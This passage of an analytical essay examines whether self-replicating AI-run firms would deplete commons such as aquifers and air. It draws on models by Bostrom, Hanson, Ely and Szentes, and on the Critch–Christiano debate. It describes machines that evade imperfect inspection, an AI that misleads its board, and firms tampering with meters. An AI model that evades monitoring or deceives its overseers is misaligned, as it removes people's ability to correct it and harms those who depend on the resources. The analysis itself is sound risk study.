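Licences can do more if their number is limited or an official must approve each one. Suppose an office can check 20 well applications a week and copied firms send it 10,000, which would take almost ten years to check. If nobody may drill before approval, the backlog protects the aquifer. It also holds up a farmer who needs to replace a broken pump, unless the office keeps a separate queue for existing users. If applications are instead approved automatically after 60 days without an answer, almost all the new firms can drill.

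Liability, the duty to pay for harm, should in principle deter any firm, but it works poorly when the firm has little to lose. Suppose a firm can gain $50,000 by overpumping, causes $200,000 of damage and has an even chance of being caught. If it had to pay for all the damage when caught, it would expect to lose $50,000 overall. But if it owns only $10,000 besides that gain, a court can take at most $60,000, so the firm expects to gain $20,000 overall. Its owner can then start another copy, unless the law also holds the owner responsible. Requiring every firm to deposit $200,000 before it starts pumping would restore the deterrent, but small human users might not be able to afford the deposit.

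Governments could also act through the data centres that host the firms. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A US rule requiring data centres to identify who controlled the firms they hosted could therefore reach most of the copies. It would take longer to reach firms that ran smaller models on their own machines.

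Binder doubts that regulation could stop automation altogether, because factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and other places would feel pressure to allow them too. Arizona's farm investors did much the same when nearby basins restricted pumping. But a community can protect its aquifer just by stopping the pumps above it, because robots that go elsewhere cannot take its water. Moving the factories would not protect the atmosphere, which would need limits in every country where they might go.

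## Whether the human evidence carries over to self-replicating firms

Self-replication by firms would make some of the failures in the human record much more likely and leave others about as likely, but it might prevent a few. The effect depends on how each failure comes about.

### What copying changes

To have a rule in force before a commons is full, people must start work on the rule while the commons still has room for all the growth that will happen before they finish.

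| Users double every | Time needed to make a rule | How full the commons can be when people start |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 10 years | 82% |
| Month | 1 year | 0.02% |
| Month | 1 week | 85% |

If firms doubled every month, people who needed a year to make a rule would have to start when the commons had almost no users. Most human procedures would be too slow. But a community that could decide within a week would grow only as much in that time as a slowly growing village does in ten years. Software might decide that fast, but its users would still have to agree on who gives something up. The agents in Rehm's simulation could pass a law in a single round, yet they rejected nearly every proposal to expel a named member.

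A surge of newcomers makes exclusion harder where defenders have to catch intruders one at a time. The patrols at Río Lagartos could seize a few boats but not 40. If newcomers aren't allowed to start without a permit, thousands of extra applications only lengthen the queue. Using a physical commons also requires equipment such as a boat or a pump, which is harder to hide than a program.

Copying does the most damage under rules that allot shares or votes by head count. A new net at Mawelle cost a family years of income, while copying a firm might take a few hours of computing. Copies could also take control of rule-making. Maine's lobster zones change their rules by a two-thirds vote. If one member of a 100-member zone could copy itself, and each copy had a vote, 197 copies would give it enough votes to pass any rule. West Basin's pumpers avoided this problem by requiring agreement from the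 holders of 80% of the water rights, rather than from 80% of the pumpers. Fixed shares of the total take give the same protection.

Norms are where copying could help. The earlier formula for the share of users who follow the norms assumed that every newcomer starts out untrained. Suppose instead that a fraction s of newcomers already have the norms. If users learn at a rate λ and their number grows at a rate g, the long-run share is

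x = (λ + sg)/(λ + g)

In a slowly growing village, the result depends mostly on learning. When users double every week, g is so much larger than λ that x is almost exactly s. A population of fast copies therefore has whatever norms the copied firms had. Copies of a careful firm may already know the norms, unlike the settlers on Buvuma. But if the original was careless, its many copies will be careless too, and they will multiply too fast to be taught.

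Hidden use could become easier or harder to find. The Mojave Water Agency negotiated mainly with users who pumped at least 500 acre-feet a year, and a firm that pumped 5,000 could fall below that threshold by splitting into 11 equal firms. However, a meter on a well measures the water drawn, whoever owns the pump. Damage to an aquifer would appear no sooner than it does now, so fast growth would make meters more urgent.

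### Users who can do without the resource

The case for near-certain collapse rests on speed and on how copied firms differ from Ostrom's users. The fishers of Alanya and Maine lived on their catch, so they suffered when it fell. Firms run by AI may not need breathable air or fresh water, so they could ruin either without harming themselves.

In the entry model, a boat's profit falls as the stock S falls, which eventually stops the fleet from growing. If an automated factory pollutes a valley's air, its profit does not depend on how clean the air is, so S drops out of the equation. New factories keep arriving at the same rate however bad the air becomes, until they run short of something else. The damage doesn't appear in their accounts either, so the rule lag may never begin unless somebody outside the industry measures the air.

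Human-run firms that pollute have incentives similar to those of self-replicating firms, but their managers and workers breathe the polluted air and can complain, strike or vote. The difference is smaller for water, because the data centres that self-replicating firms run on use it for cooling.

### Selection among copies

Even if most copied firms were restrained at first, that majority might not last. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), considers what would happen if human minds could run as software. Their population could double in days or less, because a copy needs no childhood, but wealth could not grow that fast. Unless somebody limited copying, average income would fall until most minds could not afford to copy themselves often. Minds that spent anything on humour, friendship or art would then lose ground to minds that only worked.

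According to Bostrom, the less competitive kind in such a competition may either lose its resources and die out or keep its numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. A shrinking share could be harmless to people whose property is secure, but it is much less safe for people who share an aquifer, because every new pump lowers their water too.

Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds to rule out this future, though he does not predict it. If evolution does lead that way, the only remedy he sees is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which need not be a world government.

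In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a similar process among settlers who spread from star to star. Nobody can enforce property rights to an empty star system, so the first to arrive gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships meant to found the next colonies. Settlers who stay to enjoy a place fall behind. Eventually, everyone at the frontier descends from settlers who did whatever let them sustain the highest average speed. On average, only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, so most of the effort is wasted.

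Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The comparison implies that firms in a hurry would deplete easily harvested stocks first and pass over resources that yield returns slowly, so some commons would be fairly safe.

The result holds only if settlers differ from one another, decide for themselves, and have competed for a long time. *The Great Filter* makes the related point that others come to outnumber settlers who linger or choose not to replicate. But in Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. *Space races* questions how much time selection would have. If settlers make long jumps, they pass through few generations, and competition may lead them to different strategies.

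The argument may apply to firms much sooner than to settlers in space, because copying shortens the generations. Suppose 1% of firms are greedy and double every 11 days, while the rest are restrained and double every 12. The greedy firms make up half the total after the restrained firms have doubled about 73 times, which takes less than two and a half years. With doubling times of 11 and 12 months, it would take about 73 years.

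No population could double 73 times, since a single firm would then have more than a billion trillion descendants. Most of the change would therefore have to come from copies replacing firms that close. Once the hardware is full, how often firms fail and who may replace them could matter more than how fast firms can copy themselves.

### A market that rewards greedy machines

Economists often expect prices to limit such behaviour, because a machine that wastes its owner's money should sell for little. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examined that expectation in a model economy where machines build machines.

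Each machine turns electricity into output, and its software determines how the output is used. A machine of type h first builds h copies of itself, including the software, and then uses any remaining output to make goods for people. The economy has to replace each machine once per round, so the efficient type has h = 1. People decide how much electricity each machine gets but cannot change its software, and the total supply of electricity is fixed. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine with a slightly higher h.

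What happens next depends on what buyers know:

- **They can identify every type.** Prices can then keep greedy machines out. If a greedy machine is worth nothing, firms lose money by giving it enough electricity to multiply, and it never spreads.
- **They cannot tell the types apart.** A greedy machine gets as much electricity as any other and leaves more than one copy each round. The only stable outcome is one in which machines use all the electricity to build machines and people get no goods at all.
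- **They see a slightly inaccurate measurement of how many copies a machine made.** The only stable outcome is again the one with no goods for people, however small the inaccuracy.

The last result is surprising, because a very accurate measurement seems almost as good as a perfect one. Ely and Szentes explain it by comparing a greedy machine's gain with its risk of detection. If the largest possible error is a, an efficient machine can produce a reading as high as 1 + a, so only a higher reading proves that a machine is greedy. Suppose buyers destroy all of a machine's copies whenever that happens. On average, the greedy machine still leaves at least this many copies:

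h × G(1 + a − h)

G(x) is the chance that the error is x or less. For an efficient machine the expression equals 1. If h is slightly above 1, the gain from extra copies is small, but the risk of detection is much smaller, because errors close to the maximum are very rare.

The next table works through an example in which a is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit.

| Extra copies a machine makes | Chance of detection | Copies it leaves per round, at least |
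|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

In this example, buyers can stop a machine that makes 5% too many copies, but one that makes 1% too many spreads.

Ely and Szentes prove which outcome is stable but not how long the economy takes to reach it. In the example, the 1% type could need up to about 1,900 rounds to grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. With measurements ten times as precise, even the fastest-spreading type could need about 184,000 rounds. If a round lasted a year, people would have many centuries to notice the problem and rewrite the software, a possibility the model excludes. If a round lasted a week, 1,900 rounds would take about 36 years.

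The proof also assumes that errors become smoothly less likely as they get larger. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would face a 5% chance of detection, and prices could keep it out. Real measurements could have either kind of error, so the theorem shows that imperfect inspection is a serious risk but doesn't predict what will happen.

Consumers own and sell the electricity in this model, so it is not a commons. This makes the result more worrying, because it suggests private property might not protect people either if they cannot fully check what their machines do.

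### Critch and Christiano on the production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how competition among automated companies could use up what people need to live. Companies first use software to advise their managers and then to replace them, because companies that automate less fall behind. Those in materials, construction and utilities come to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that no longer needs anyone outside it. Meanwhile, they sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and relax their own. Eventually the companies deplete or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

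Critch retells the story with different jobs disappearing first, and the ending stays the same. Critch argues that competition pushes every company in the same direction, so correcting one would not be enough, and wants researchers to work on ways for companies and countries to bargain their way out of the race. The stories illustrate the argument but are not evidence that events would unfold this way.

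Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their owners want), replied that the story never explains why the shareholders lose out. A company whose AI serves its shareholders can build and trade as efficiently as any rival, then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders want, which presumably includes breathable air. Its AI chief executive would also tell the board where events were heading. An AI that kept the board content while leading it to disaster would be clearly misaligned, and alignment research already aims to prevent that.

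Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little to make an owner lose out to competitors. Suppose companies on average reinvest 99% of their income and one owner reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimates that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the decline is slow, and taxes or wars can shift far more wealth in much less time. Christiano cites a similar argument about space, in which settlers with good values race to the frontier as fast as Hanson's settlers and only afterwards spend their resources on good lives. They lose almost nothing by waiting, but they need a lot of patience.

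Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A company loses business when its AI waits for the board's approval, so each board tells its AI to ask less often, while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same.

Christiano's reply only partly addresses the problem of a commons. It restores the stake in the resource that machines lack, because the owners need air and water even if their companies do not. But a company that does exactly what its owners want will still overpump a shared aquifer if the owners gain more than they lose, just as Hardin's herders overgrazed the pasture. Christiano accepts that aligned systems will not automatically be good at bargaining. The owners may also live far from the aquifer and have no more stake in its future than the foreign buyers had in Maine's urchins. Alignment would make human extinction much less likely, but it would not solve the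 ordinary problem of the commons and would speed it up.

### Local and global resources

Selection does not always favour the harvesters who take the most. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* simulates 500 harvesters on a grid of 1,681 patches. They breed, fight over territory and sometimes copy a heavier neighbour. Some take no more than the resource can replace, and others take as much as they can. The researchers ran the simulation with a separate stock on each patch and then with a single stock for everybody.

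| | Separate local stocks | One global stock |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 98% of runs reached step 1,000 | Every run collapsed, on average at step 123 |
| Competition between groups | Favoured restraint 96% of the time | Worked against restraint 71% of the time |
| Competition within groups | Favoured restraint 12% of the time | Worked against restraint 78% of the time |

The percentages for competition between and within local groups cover the first half of the run, when most of the change took place.

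When stocks were local, greedy harvesters ruined their own surroundings and died, and restrained ones slowly spread into the space they left. Groups whose members defended a common boundary and monitored each other's harvests came to dominate, as Ostrom's principles would suggest. Before this happened, many harvesters died, and by step 100 the population's total mass averaged 40% of its early peak. When all harvesters shared one global stock, restraint gave a group no advantage because others could take what it left.

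This would help protect a local commons, such as an aquifer or a fishery, but not the atmosphere. Copied firms could weaken that protection, however. A simulated harvester could move only to a neighbouring patch, so greedy groups tended to die along with their land. A firm that had emptied one aquifer could start copies above another, like a roving bandit, and never suffer from the damage. A local commons would then need a guarded boundary to keep its protection.

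The simulated harvesters also cannot think ahead or sign a treaty. The researchers say that real global resources need not collapse, and point out that countries protected the ozone layer.

### What could keep a commons going

Copies of a firm need not act as rivals if one company owns them all and directs them together, because that company bears the losses each copy causes the others. In the model of the net-building race, a single owner wasted nothing, so the number of owners can matter more than the number of firms.

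But a single owner also has to want the resource to last. Fish left in the sea are an investment, so leaving them there makes financial sense only if they grow in value about as fast as money would elsewhere. Where other investments earn 5% a year, many stocks can grow that fast. In a fully automated economy like the one Binder describes, equipment could double in less than a year. An owner with that alternative might do better to sell almost any stock of fish or timber at once and build factories with the money. Rising prices or the cost of catching the last fish might prevent this. Still, the fast growth that makes copying possible would also increase the money an owner gives up by waiting, even if the owner has no rivals.

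Monitoring can get faster as the users do. A meter could report every minute, and a program could stop a pump as soon as it reached its limit, without a meeting or a vote. In Wu and Xiao's simulation, a public record kept most decision-makers informed as the population grew, but gossip did not. Automatic enforcement would remove much of the delay, which was a large part of the trouble in Maine and Los Angeles, but people would still have to agree on a limit, and somebody would have to prevent firms from tampering with the meters.

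Governments can also close entry by controlling physical resources that every copy of a firm needs. A firm can copy its software overnight but not a power line or a well, and most AI chips are in a few countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that countries will find it harder to agree on limits to AI development than on nuclear weapons, partly because AI has low barriers to entry and nobody can easily verify compliance. But a limit on the water drawn from a well is much easier to check, because an inspector need not understand the software that runs the pump.

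These defences work best together. Inherited norms help little if greedier variants replace the original firms, but an enforced limit on the total take would stop those variants from profiting by overuse. Common ownership reduces the number of parties who must agree on the limit, and control over wells or power gives somebody the means to enforce it.

### Testing the words "close to certain"

When people depend on many commons, at least one can be very likely to collapse even if each is likely to survive. Suppose there are 20 separate commons, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of copied firms. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one collapses is about 88%.

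Failures among copied firms would probably be correlated, because copies share software and therefore flaws. The next table keeps each commons at 90% and changes only how the failures are linked.

| How the failures are linked | Chance that all 20 survive | Chance that all 20 collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | Practically zero |
| A 5% chance of a shared flaw that ruins all 20, otherwise independent | 32% | 5% |
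| All survive or collapse together | 90% | 10% |

On average, two commons collapse in every row. Shared causes make it more likely that no commons collapses, but they also create a real chance that all of them collapse at once. If a region can replace the fish from one lost fishery with fish from another, independent failures are much less dangerous than failures with a shared cause.

The 12% figure matters only if all 20 commons must survive. People can live without most fisheries but not without air. If farmland, drinking water and oxygen, the three items on Critch's list, each had a 90% chance of surviving and their failures were independent, the chance of keeping all three would be 73%.

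A small yearly risk can also become a large one over time. A commons with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, while one with a 5% chance has only an 8% chance. Hanson's argument and the theorem of Ely and Szentes are about this kind of long-run risk. They imply that a bad outcome is very likely if the same pressure continues indefinitely and nobody ever acts to reduce it. This is a much weaker claim than that collapse is nearly certain soon after copied firms appear.

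In the 2021 discussion of the production web, Critch also stopped short of near-certainty, putting the chance of human extinction this century through such a race at 10% or more. This is a personal judgement about extinction, not about the loss of a particular commons, but it shows that people can take the danger seriously without thinking it inevitable.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept the human evidence and still disagree about what copied firms would do, because they assume different things about the world those firms would enter.

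| Question | Collapse is likely if | A commons can survive if | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do people limit the total take? | They wait for signs of damage | They act before the copies arrive | Whether governments cap the use of resources that are still plentiful |
| Can anyone spot slightly greedier firms? | Small changes escape notice and spread | Inspectors find and correct them within a few generations | Trials in which inspectors look for deliberately altered firms |
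| Who owns the copies? | Many rivals, or one owner in a hurry | A few owners who gain by keeping the resource | Records of who controls each firm and what its investments earn |
| Who can overrule the firms? | Nobody who needs the resource | Owners or governments who need it | How often companies let AI act without approval |
| Can firms escape the damage they do? | They can move on, or everyone shares one resource | The resource is local and its boundary holds | Whether neighbouring places restrict entry together |

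The timing of the limit probably matters most. Once a cap on the total take is enforced, greedy variants can compete for larger shares but cannot increase the total, so the firms' owners and inherited norms matter less. People who expect collapse can reply that somebody has to keep enforcing the cap against firms that may grow richer every year. Mawelle's limit failed when politicians began to grant exceptions. Copied firms could seek an exception in thousands of places at once, and if one official granted it, the other firms would ask for the same.
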